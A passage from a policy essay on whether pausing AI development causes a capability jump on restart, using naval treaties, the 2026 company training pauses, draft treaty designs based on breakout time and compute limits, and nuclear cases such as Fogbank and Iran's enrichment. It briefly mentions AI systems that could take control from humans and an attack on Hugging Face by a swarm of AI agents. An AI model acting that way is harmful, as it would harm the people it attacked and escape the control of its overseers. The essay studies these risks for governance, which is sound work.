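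The objection is good, and it weakens Heninger's base rate more than Stein-Perlman's argument. Compute can be the tightest limit at the start of a pause but not at the end. Once chips are plentiful, the next limit might be a shortage of data or of engineers who can keep a very large training run from failing. A jump would carry developers as far as that limit, and nobody knows how far away it is.

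### Warships after the naval treaties

Another reader proposed a historical case that Heninger had not examined. After the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the main naval powers largely stopped building new battleships and limited the size and guns of the few they did build. The United States looked for better performance within the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships and Japan finally left. The treaty system ended in 1936, and a few years later the American navy was growing very quickly. The reader saw this as a pause followed by overhang. Aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years, with stronger engines and better ways of attacking ships, so each new aircraft carrier was a far better weapon than one built in the 1920s.

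The surge was real. The US Navy grew from 790 active ships in 1941 to 6,768 in 1945, according to its historical office, the Naval History and Heritage Command. Tonnage rose nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945, by the reader's figures.

Heninger looked into the case and consulted Bean, a naval blogger. He found a dataset of national tonnage from 1865 to 2011 that seemed to show overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power. Bean persuaded him not to trust it, because it mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, got some well-known dates wrong, and in places seemed to be off by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no dataset for the period was accurate even to within a factor of two. He also argued that tonnage mostly reflects how much of its income a country decides to spend on its navy, which depends on the threat of war.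 Bean similarly argued that America built so many carriers because it was at war, and that with neither the treaties nor the war it would not have had more than thirty large ones in 1945.

The dataset Heninger rejected is probably the one Crisher and Souva describe in *Power at Sea*, since the years are the same. But they say it covers armed warships in active service, which does not fit his complaint about reserves and support vessels. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends their data to 2025 and adds 20 variables, so someone could now repeat the comparison.

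Counts of ships avoid the trouble with tonnage, and their timing supports Heninger. According to NJ Digital Highway's *The Importance of Industrial Production from Letters to Industry*, the United States had five large carriers in June 1938 and seven on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, five years after the treaties ended. It had 19 at the end of 1943 and 28 in August 1945. Ships take years to build, so the navy must have ordered some of these before Pearl Harbor, but by then Europe was already at war. The types of ship also support him. The navy went from no amphibious vessels to 2,547, more than two-fifths of the whole increase in active ships, and the treaties had not been holding back landing ships. The number of battleships, which the treaties had restricted most, only rose from 17 to 23.

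War therefore explains the surge much better than stored capacity does. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because a war could also end an AI pause. A government that abandoned a pause in a crisis would spend as if its survival were at stake, and the reader argued that the pace of American building was a strategic surprise that Japan's plans could not cope with. Shipyards still had to build every carrier, whereas a government leaving an AI pause could start training on the chips already in data centres, if the pause had left them there. The naval case is weak evidence that a planned end to a pause would cause a jump, but it is a good reason to worry about a pause that collapses in a crisis.

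### The company pauses of 2026

Two AI companies paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and made the restart depend on better safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

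These pauses provide almost no evidence about catch-up. In Stein-Perlman's terms, a company that only resumes after a two-week halt ends up two weeks behind, while one that catches up ends up on schedule. Ordinary delays in release dates are larger than that two-week difference. The halts were also too short to test the mechanisms that are supposed to prevent catch-up, because a few weeks is not enough time for a generation of students to choose other careers or for much new hardware to accumulate. Other companies kept training and could pass on their experience through publications and staff who changed jobs.

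Both companies paused to improve their safeguards, so even if someone could measure a slow restart, it might reflect extra checks rather than lost momentum. The pauses did show that a company can interrupt part of its training and resume within weeks, which suggests that very short halts do little lasting damage to its capacity. To learn more from a longer pause, researchers would need the schedule the company had planned before it stopped, its later results on the same internal tests, and a record of how much compute it used to get them.

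## The view that the danger depends on what a pause freezes

Governments that agree to a pause can choose what it covers, and their choice affects how far AI capability could jump afterwards. Some supporters of a pause therefore use nuclear arms control as a guide to designing one. They want to keep every AI developer well short of a dangerous system, as the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran well short of a bomb.

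### A limit measured in years

The September 2026 essay *AI breakout time* applies the idea most directly. It considers several simpler limits: freezing each company where it is, letting the laggards catch up with the leader, forbidding only systems that are dangerous in themselves, and capping the number of chips a company holds. It objects that the best model permitted under these limits is also a tool for building the next one. Researchers use the model to improve their training methods and test new ideas, whereas enriched uranium does not help its owner to enrich more. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system therefore takes less time than the fifth before it. A model 80 per cent of the way there might be harmless and still allow a violator to cover the rest before anyone noticed.

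The author would therefore set the limit by breakout time, requiring at least two to three years. This is the time needed to race to a system that could take control from humans, help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, or develop its own successors without human help.

The wide margin allows for a bad estimate. The author insists on one real year because institutions react slowly and many hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. Both examples assume that the estimate is three times the real length. The same error would turn two years, the lower end of the proposed range, into eight months, which is less than the year the author requires.

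Existing models may already be too strong for such a limit. The author believed in September 2026 that AI was one to two years from fully improving itself, and suggested destroying the weights (the trained parameters) of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. That would set developers back only to the level of the best open-weight models, which the author put six to eight months behind the leaders. At the current pace, breakout time would rise to between 18 and 32 months, which could still be less than two years. A violator would probably move more slowly than today's whole industry, because it would have fewer chips and weaker models to help. The proposal would ensure this by limiting how many chips anyone may hold. Governments could trade one limit against the other, for instance by permitting a stronger model but half as many chips.

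They would also have to adjust the limits during the pause. In the author's example, the rules permit Model 8, which is 20 per cent more powerful than Model 7. Someone then leaks a method that makes training 20 per cent more efficient, so the authority in charge orders Model 8 destroyed and lowers the limit to Model 7. If someone instead releases a powerful open-weight model that breaks the limit, nobody can recall it, so the authority cuts the number of chips each organisation may hold.

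### Detection and response

A long breakout time is useful only if other governments can act within it. Let *B* be the breakout time, *D* the time from the start of a violation until others detect it, and *R* the time they then need to stop it. The proposal works against a violator only if *B* > *D* + *R*.

If a pause has a breakout time of 30 months, and governments need 12 months to detect a violation and 9 more to stop it, they can stop a violator with 9 months to spare. Suppose researchers then find better methods that halve the breakout time to 15 months, while detection and response take as long as before. A violator who started then would finish six months before governments could stop it, without buying any extra chips. A 30 per cent fall in the breakout time would have been enough to use up the whole margin. To restore the nine-month margin, governments would have to raise the breakout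 time back to 30 months, by permitting only weaker models or fewer chips, or cut detection and response from 21 months to 6.

In practice, better methods would probably slow detection too, because a project that needs fewer chips is easier to hide. *D* and *R* also vary. If inspectors take a year on average to find a secret project, they will take much longer to find some, and governments have to plan for those.

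A state that withdraws openly makes *D* almost zero. It can also use every chip on its territory, including those that inspectors had been watching, so *B* may be much shorter than for a secret project.

### What the MIRI draft would freeze

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe, and MIRI has written a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of what such an agreement could look like. It defines breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it,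 so the definition includes a race between the violator and the enforcers.

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The 10²⁴ limit is lower than the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low partly to leave room for better methods.

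Within 120 days, each country would also have to place every large group of chips in a declared facility, open to inspection. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would search for chips already in circulation and track new ones as they left the factory.

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need about a week for a run of 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁴ would take them a hundred weeks, so a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for breaking the limit. A hidden data centre would be more useful. The researchers think that intelligence services could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100s. A site of that size has 625 times the computing power of the sixteen chips, and at the same speed per chip it would finish a run of 10²⁴ in little more than a day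 and one of 10²⁶ in less than four months. Real runs on that many chips would be slower, but a site just too small for intelligence services to notice could still complete very large runs. To find it, the coalition would depend on sales records, local police, inspections and whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues raise the objection that keeping the chips leaves breakout time too short. If the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, and others could easily intervene. They decided against this so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, and they rely instead on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. In the inequality, they accept a shorter *B* and try to make up for it with a shorter *D* and *R*. Gathering the chips in known places helps with both, because other countries can more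 easily watch them and, if necessary, disable them.

This works better against a country that cheats secretly than against one that withdraws openly. A country that expelled the inspectors would already have its chips in working data centres. The largest data centres hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and, at the same ideal speed, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks. Other countries would have to disable them almost at once. The draft provides for sanctions first and then stronger measures to disrupt the project, so the outcome would depend on how quickly governments were willing to move from one to the other.

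The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary, because a limit on training does not stop models from improving through better methods. They cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over capability, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after the next, and less than a single H100 by the end of the third. Inspectors would soon have to consider people's home computers. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most large language models, reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach quite different from deep learning that needs far fewer chips.

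### Comparing the designs

The numbers invented earlier for Heninger's five-year ban, a factor of 32 from more compute and another 32 from better methods, illustrate how much the choice matters. Suppose the limit on training starts at the size of the largest run then possible, and a research ban holds progress in methods to one doubling instead of five. Developers may use any better methods they find in runs within the limit. The table compares the position after five years, counting the last run before the pause as 1.

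| Design | Largest permitted run | Largest possible run | Possible run divided by permitted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training only | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| Limit on training and no growth in chips | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Limit on training and a research ban, with chips still growing | 2 | 64 | 32 |
| Limit on training, no growth in chips and a research ban | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Limit on training that rises fourfold, with no other controls | 128 | 1,024 | 8 |

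If the rules ended suddenly, developers could jump from the largest permitted run to the largest possible one. The last column shows the size of that jump. A freeze on chips removes the jump, because permitted runs already use all available hardware. However, it hardly pauses progress, because better methods keep improving permitted models until they match a run 32 times larger. A slow rise cuts the jump from 32 times to 8 and gives people experience with stronger models along the way. It would not stop a violator with access to the chips from training a system equivalent to a run 1,024 times larger than any before the pause.

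For breakout, the largest possible training run matters most, and only chip limits combined with a research ban keep it close to its starting level. That combination is also the most burdensome, since it stops an industry from growing and forbids people to publish or even pursue certain ideas.

The MIRI draft is closest to the table's third design, because it restricts research and tracks new chips but leaves the factories open. It would keep the largest possible training run far smaller than a limit on training alone would. But when the restrictions ended, the largest run could grow by the same ratio, unless chip makers built less while their customers could not train. Scher and colleagues would set conditions for lifting the restrictions, possibly including several years of success in alignment research and a globally monitored AI project that would proceed with caution. With one supervised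 project in charge, companies would not all be free to use the stored chips on the same day.

### Slowing down without a stop

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project treat a complete pause as a stopgap during which companies could use their chips only to serve customers. They would then replace it with a rule that slows progress. They admit that during the pause companies might still build up training data for later use, and that human engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

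One such rule would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This handles accumulation better than a fixed cap on training, under which a company can store up more every year. Whenever the nine-month rule ended, a company could start using models up to nine months newer than before, but this reserve would be no larger after ten years than after one. Lifland and colleagues also expect the rule to slow progress most at high levels of capability, whereas giving research a fixed share of compute would gain most of its time earlier, when they think extra time is worth less.

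*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) is the best-known case for slowing down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sharply accelerated progress, and that an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face showed what might go wrong. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian ones. By pacing, he did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. None of these reasons involves accumulation. He objected to earlier calls for a pause on the grounds that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much. This is close to Belrose's argument about safety research, but it does not depend on any jump.

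Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gave three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. Overhang was again not among them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party, since the first reason would then no longer apply.

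Amodei's proposals would still affect what builds up. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to create its successors, except in safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Like the nine-month rule, this would hold back a fixed amount however long the rule stayed in force. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Amodei also preferred capability thresholds to caps on computing power. According to Diario TI, an agency would block the training or release of models that crossed a threshold until safety measures had improved to match, but he didn't suggest values for the thresholds. If safety work took years to catch up, chips and methods would meanwhile accumulate much as they would in a pause.

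The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that in September he had also backed limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with stronger protection against model theft. Such limits would lengthen one rival's breakout time while American companies went on adding chips. That might make a slowdown safer for the United States, but it would give China a reason to refuse the kind of joint limit MIRI has in mind. Others thought the whole approach was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quoted Representative Greg Casar, who had proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

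### Whether the limits would hold

Research would be the hardest part to freeze. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* notes that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a good deal of leverage, but ideas don't depend on a supply chain like that. The software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks may be only a few hundred lines of ordinary code, and testing changes to it takes far less compute than a training run. Scher and colleagues hope that enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, and inspectors could interview them. They also expect the list of approved techniques to expose some secret work, since an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would suggest a breach of the ban. But their definition of the methods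 behind frontier models leaves out those that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts.

AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Their draft concentrates on training because controls on use would be more invasive. Less than a year later, Amodei wrote that AI across the industry had begun to build its successors. If he is right, a treaty signed now would need some of the controls on use that the draft tried to avoid.

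Unless the research ban worked very well, governments would have to keep lowering the permitted level. With methods improving threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² in a little over four years to hold capability steady. If the ban cut progress to a quarter of that pace, the same fall would take about 17 years. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could refuse because its companies' customers relied on the models in question.

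Destroying a model's weights would be harder still to enforce. A company or an intelligence service could keep a copy on a few disks. Inspectors can count dismantled warheads and guard the material from them, but they can't prove that no copy of a model's weights exists. A violator with a hidden copy would regain the forbidden model immediately. Even without a copy, the engineers who trained the model would remember how, and could probably train it again faster than the first time. In either case, the breakout times calculated for a world without GPT-6 would be too long.

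All of these limits also require someone to decide in advance where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a new system's capabilities before training it. Their treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the treaty treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute thresholds because tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They would use broad capability tests only to recalibrate the threshold when a new model matched an older one using less compute. Amodei's thresholds are based on capability, so they face the problem that both groups use compute limits to avoid.

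Estimating breakout time also requires guessing how long a team would take to reach a level that nobody has seen. A wide margin is sensible given this uncertainty, but it pushes the permitted level down towards models that people already use. *AI breakout time* had reached that point by September 2026, and would have asked governments to destroy commercial products because of what someone might build with their help.

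## Does nuclear capacity stay idle after disarmament?

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a state's capacity to build them can shrink or grow after it disarms, though people who contrast an AI pause with nuclear disarmament often assume it stays fixed. The United States forgot how to make part of one of its warheads within about twenty years. Iran, which has never built a weapon, cut the time it needed to make enough uranium for a bomb from about a year to less than two weeks.

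### Skills that die with the people who have them

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the best-known argument that nuclear capacity decays. They claimed that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. They argued that if design work stops and the last designers die without training successors, nuclear weapons will in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and building them again will partly require reinventing them.

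Some of the evidence comes from the original American bomb project. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that in 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the design. Less than three years later, his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the trouble had come from engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

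Later programmes found this work hard to repeat even though they had its results. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had help from scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it needed five years and ended up with a different design. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design and still spent several years learning to make it work.

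These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of design. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually takes far more money and labour than design, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. A former nuclear power might still have its plutonium in storage under inspection, or a civilian industry that could supply some.

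He and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that a new recruit with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook but gave up. The designers had a reason to stress how fragile their skill was, because many of them were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge either.

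An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s seems to point the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They designed a plutonium bomb that experts thought would work, but they never had to build anything. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result. They therefore had some help from the people whose skill they were supposed to do without. The experiment shows that a few good physicists can recover the main ideas, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept, but it provides little evidence about the need for workshop skills, which delayed the Soviet and British copies.

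A disarmed state would also have advantages that Los Alamos lacked in 1943. It would know that the bomb works and which approaches to try. It could buy computers and many of the instruments that early programmes had to invent, and engineers from nuclear power stations would already know how to handle radioactive metals. But equipment alone is not enough. Iraq bought a great deal of it in the 1980s, and a shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons it still had no bomb by 1991.

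The quickest way around the loss of skill is to build a crude bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, said that nothing in their research ruled out a simple device built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. South Africa had to some extent done this. The loss of skill would therefore delay a modern arsenal more than a first bomb, and a first bomb is what people fear most in a disarmed world.

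### Fogbank and the missing pits

The clearest example of nuclear skills decaying comes from the United States, which had not disarmed. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material made in the 1980s for the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. In 2000 the government began planning to refurbish the warheads, but Ford recounts that nobody could make Fogbank any more. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American warheads, had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

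Engineers developed a new process that met modern safety rules, but the material it produced was not quite right. They succeeded only in 2008, and at first did not know why. Further study showed that the old process had accidentally introduced an impurity that the material needed, and the new process had left it out. Technicians now add the impurity on purpose. Even if the agency had kept all the original workers, they could not have passed this on, because they hadn't known it.

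People disagreed at the time about whether this was really a loss of skill. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, an agency spokesman denied that the agency had lost crucial skills, though he admitted that keeping experienced scientists and training new ones was a continuing worry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, thought the press had drawn the wrong lesson. It read the government auditors' findings as evidence of bad management, because the agency knew that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks and had a plan for dealing with it, but did not carry it out. The result was $69 million in extra costs and a delay of at least a year.

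Both accounts can be true. Good managers would have started sooner and lost less time, but they would still have had to rediscover the process. The length of the delay matters more here than its cause. A rich country with thousands of working warheads and no great urgency lost about a year on one material.

Plutonium pits, the cores of the bombs that set off modern warheads, took much longer. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made them until 1989, when environmental problems closed it in the middle of a production run. Los Alamos had to develop new ways of machining, welding and inspecting pits, and delivered its first new one in 2003. Because it had less space, it cast its pits instead of working the metal into shape as Rocky Flats had, which slightly changed how they performed. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons, so its scientists had to show by other means that the difference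 did not matter. The pit passed the NNSA's review only in 2007.

One expert told Ford, "We could do it after ten years," but said it had been very hard and wondered whether it could be done after twenty or fifty. Los Alamos then made about thirty plutonium pits over several years, never more than eleven in one year, and stopped. In October 2024, 35 years after Rocky Flats closed, it completed the first pit approved for a new warhead, the W87-1. Federal law requires the country to be able to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked for a single schedule covering all plutonium work. According to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had still not produced that schedule by December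 2025.

Buildings age as well. GAO found that the NNSA's major construction projects were a combined 30 years behind schedule in June 2025, up from 9 years in its 2023 report. A new uranium plant will not be fully operational until 2034, according to another GAO report. Until then, the agency will keep using a building from 1945.

All this happened in peacetime, and a government that thought its survival was at stake would work faster. It could suspend environmental rules, pay whatever skilled people asked and accept worse weapons. On the last point, one of Ford's interviewees asked whether the aim was to rebuild an advanced fighter jet from scratch or only a biplane. American warheads are small and efficient, with little margin for error, so reusing an old design of that kind may be about the worst choice for a country that has to rearm quickly.

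People are probably harder to replace than plants. In the late 1990s, 34 per cent of scientists and engineers in the American weapons complex were over fifty, compared with 20 per cent nationally. Since then the laboratories have tried to train successors on computers. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied weapons scientists, describes how these successors learn to look after devices they cannot test, partly by studying test data from the 1950s and 1960s. This preserves some of the skill, but only because a government with an arsenal has a reason to pay for it.

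Some advocates of disarmament welcome the loss of tacit knowledge. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats it as one way to make disarmament hard to undo, along with dismantling institutions and changing how people think about the weapons. Ford replies that former nuclear powers would lose this knowledge at different speeds. If one kept its experts while another let them go, the balance between them would shift without either building a weapon, and the weaker might not find out until it tried to rearm. A surprise like Fogbank could then delay it by months or years.

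### A race to rearm faster

Governments in a disarmed world could also expand their capacity deliberately. If several states kept the means to rebuild, each would worry about being slower than the others, and Ford expects a "racing race", in which they compete to shorten the time they would need. A government could do this without building a warhead, by choosing designs that are easy to assemble, replacing one difficult part with several simple ones, or making the non-nuclear components in advance and storing them. In the 1990s, American weapons plants similarly stockpiled some parts before closing the factories that made them.

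The strategist Herman Kahn gave the example of the M-60 tank, whose turret was best cast in one piece, though only a few foundries could do that. A turret made in several pieces would be slightly worse, but almost any foundry could help make it, so production could rise much faster in a crisis. Kahn also pointed to Germany between the world wars, which did research specifically to prepare for a sudden expansion of its forces.

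Countries would not be equally ready to rearm. Russia has continued to remanufacture its warheads, whereas the United States mostly inspects and maintains old ones, so Russia can probably make many more plutonium pits in a year. Ford doubts that any treaty could equalise rearmament times, because they depend on secret designs, military procedures and environmental law. Rehearsing rearmament would help a country keep its skills, but its rivals might mistake the rehearsal for actual rearmament.

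The race Ford describes is still a prediction, and it depends on a policy that a treaty could forbid. If the treaty banned weapons laboratories and warehouses of parts, most of the race would have to happen in secret.

A treaty could do much less about ordinary technological progress. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that 3D printing, precision machine tools, cheap computing and AI all make a bomb easier to build. These technologies would keep improving after disarmament because companies develop them for other purposes. AI might weaken MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument if language models trained on the scientific literature could guide inexperienced people through work that used to require an apprenticeship. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's best examples are problems that no document described, so a model can learn little about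 them from its training text.

Better technology also helps inspectors. Allison and Herzog compare the two sides with an index that subtracts the world's ability to detect a secret programme from a country's ability to hide one. They start detection at 50 and hiding at 20, which gives −30, a clear advantage for detection. In their scenarios, the means of building and hiding a bomb improve quickly and smoothly because companies pay for them, while detection improves in occasional jumps after a crisis. They chose the numbers to illustrate their reasoning, not as a forecast. But it seems right that a disarmed state's latent capacity can grow even if its government does nothing to increase it.

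### Iran's breakout time

Iran shows how fast nuclear capacity can grow when a limit weakens. Before the 2015 deal, American officials thought Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months. To lengthen this to a year, the deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride gas. It also limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the isotopes.

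The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. It installed faster centrifuges, enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and reached 60 per cent that April. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress that Iran would need about twelve days to produce enough material for a bomb, down from about twelve months in 2018.

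Better centrifuges were only part of the reason. The rest lies in the arithmetic of enrichment. Separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, depends on how concentrated the uranium is at the start, in the product and in the waste, known as tails. For one kilogram of product, the work *S* is

*S* = *V*(*p*) + *w* *V*(*t*) − *f* *V*(*s*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

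Here *p*, *t* and *s* are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, the tails and the starting material. Each kilogram of product requires *f* = (*p* − *t*)/(*s* − *t*) kilograms of starting material and leaves *w* = *f* − 1 kilograms of tails.

For 60 per cent uranium enriched to 90 per cent, a typical weapons grade, with tails of 0.3 per cent, *f* is 1.503 and *w* is 0.503. The values of *V* are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 0.081 for the starting material. The work is therefore 1.758 + 0.503 × 5.771 − 1.503 × 0.081, or about 4.5 units. The table gives the results for other starting points.

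| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in tails | Starting material per kg of 90% uranium | Separative work units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 |
| 3.67% uranium | 0.3% | 26.6 kg | 69 |
| 3.67% uranium | 0.711% | 30.2 kg | 52 |
| 60% uranium | 0.3% | 1.50 kg | 4.5 |
| 60% uranium | 20% | 1.75 kg | 2.2 |

People often quote figures of about 190, 50 and 2 units of enrichment work for the three starting materials. All three are correct, but each assumes a different tails level, meaning the share of uranium-235 left in the waste. A country in a hurry can leave more uranium-235 in the waste, which saves work but uses up more of its stock. If tails are held at 0.3 per cent, 64 per cent of the work needed for weapons-grade material is done by the time uranium reaches 3.67 per cent enrichment, and nearly 98 per cent is done by the time it reaches 60 per cent.

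The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a rough amount for one bomb. That is the amount in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. A plant that does 5,000 units of enrichment work a year has slightly more capacity than Iran was allowed to run under the deal. If its waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, the plant would need 13 months to make enough for one bomb from natural uranium, between four and five months from 3.67 per cent uranium, and nine days from 60 per cent uranium. These times exclude any delay for rearranging the centrifuges. The plant is the same in all three cases, so a limit on centrifuges achieves little if the stock of enriched uranium can grow without limit.

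The deal's cap on the stock was therefore as important as its cap on enrichment. Making one bomb would take about 740 kilograms of 3.67 per cent uranium as starting material. The deal let Iran keep at most 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains only about 200 kilograms of uranium, or about a quarter of the amount needed.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Israel also killed a number of its nuclear scientists. The IAEA estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors lost access to the uranium, and in November 2025 the agency said it still could not verify the stock's location or condition.

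Breakout time since the strikes has depended largely on that stock, which is much harder to destroy by bombing than centrifuges are. If Iran can recover it, a hidden plant with a tenth of the capacity in the example could produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb in about three months. Starting from natural uranium, the same plant would need almost eleven years.

Breakout time in this sense covers only the material. Iran would also have to turn it into a weapon, which could take months or longer. Allison and Herzog note that this stage can take place in small laboratories and is hard to observe, so inspectors have concentrated on the production of the material. Tacit knowledge also matters most at this stage, and the loss of experienced scientists probably delayed Iran most there.

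### The test moratorium of 1958–61

From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while diplomats in Geneva tried to negotiate a permanent ban. The halt was voluntary, with no treaty or inspectors. It applied only to explosions, so the rest of their weapons programmes could continue.

The laboratories kept designing weapons. Weapons scientists who remembered the period told MacKenzie that they came to rely more on computer programs and to trust the results more readily, especially after some senior colleagues left. Researchers at Los Alamos also did about 35 small experiments with real bomb materials, in which nuclear fission released less energy than a pound of high explosive. The American government did not count these as tests. Factories kept building existing designs, and the American stockpile grew from roughly 7,000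 warheads in 1958 to more than 22,000 in 1961.

In July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, but Khrushchev overruled him. The government announced the decision at the end of August and exploded the first device on 1 September. More than fifty tests followed in about two months, including the largest in history, a bomb of about 50 megatons exploded on 30 October. Its designers were able to put it together in a few months because the laboratories had never stopped work.

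The United States was less ready. It carried out a small underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after Soviet tests resumed. President John F. Kennedy complained of secret Soviet preparations and said that the country should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The United States had learnt to build up capacity deliberately during the next halt. When the Senate approved a treaty in 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, the military's conditions included well-funded laboratories and a standing ability to resume such tests promptly.

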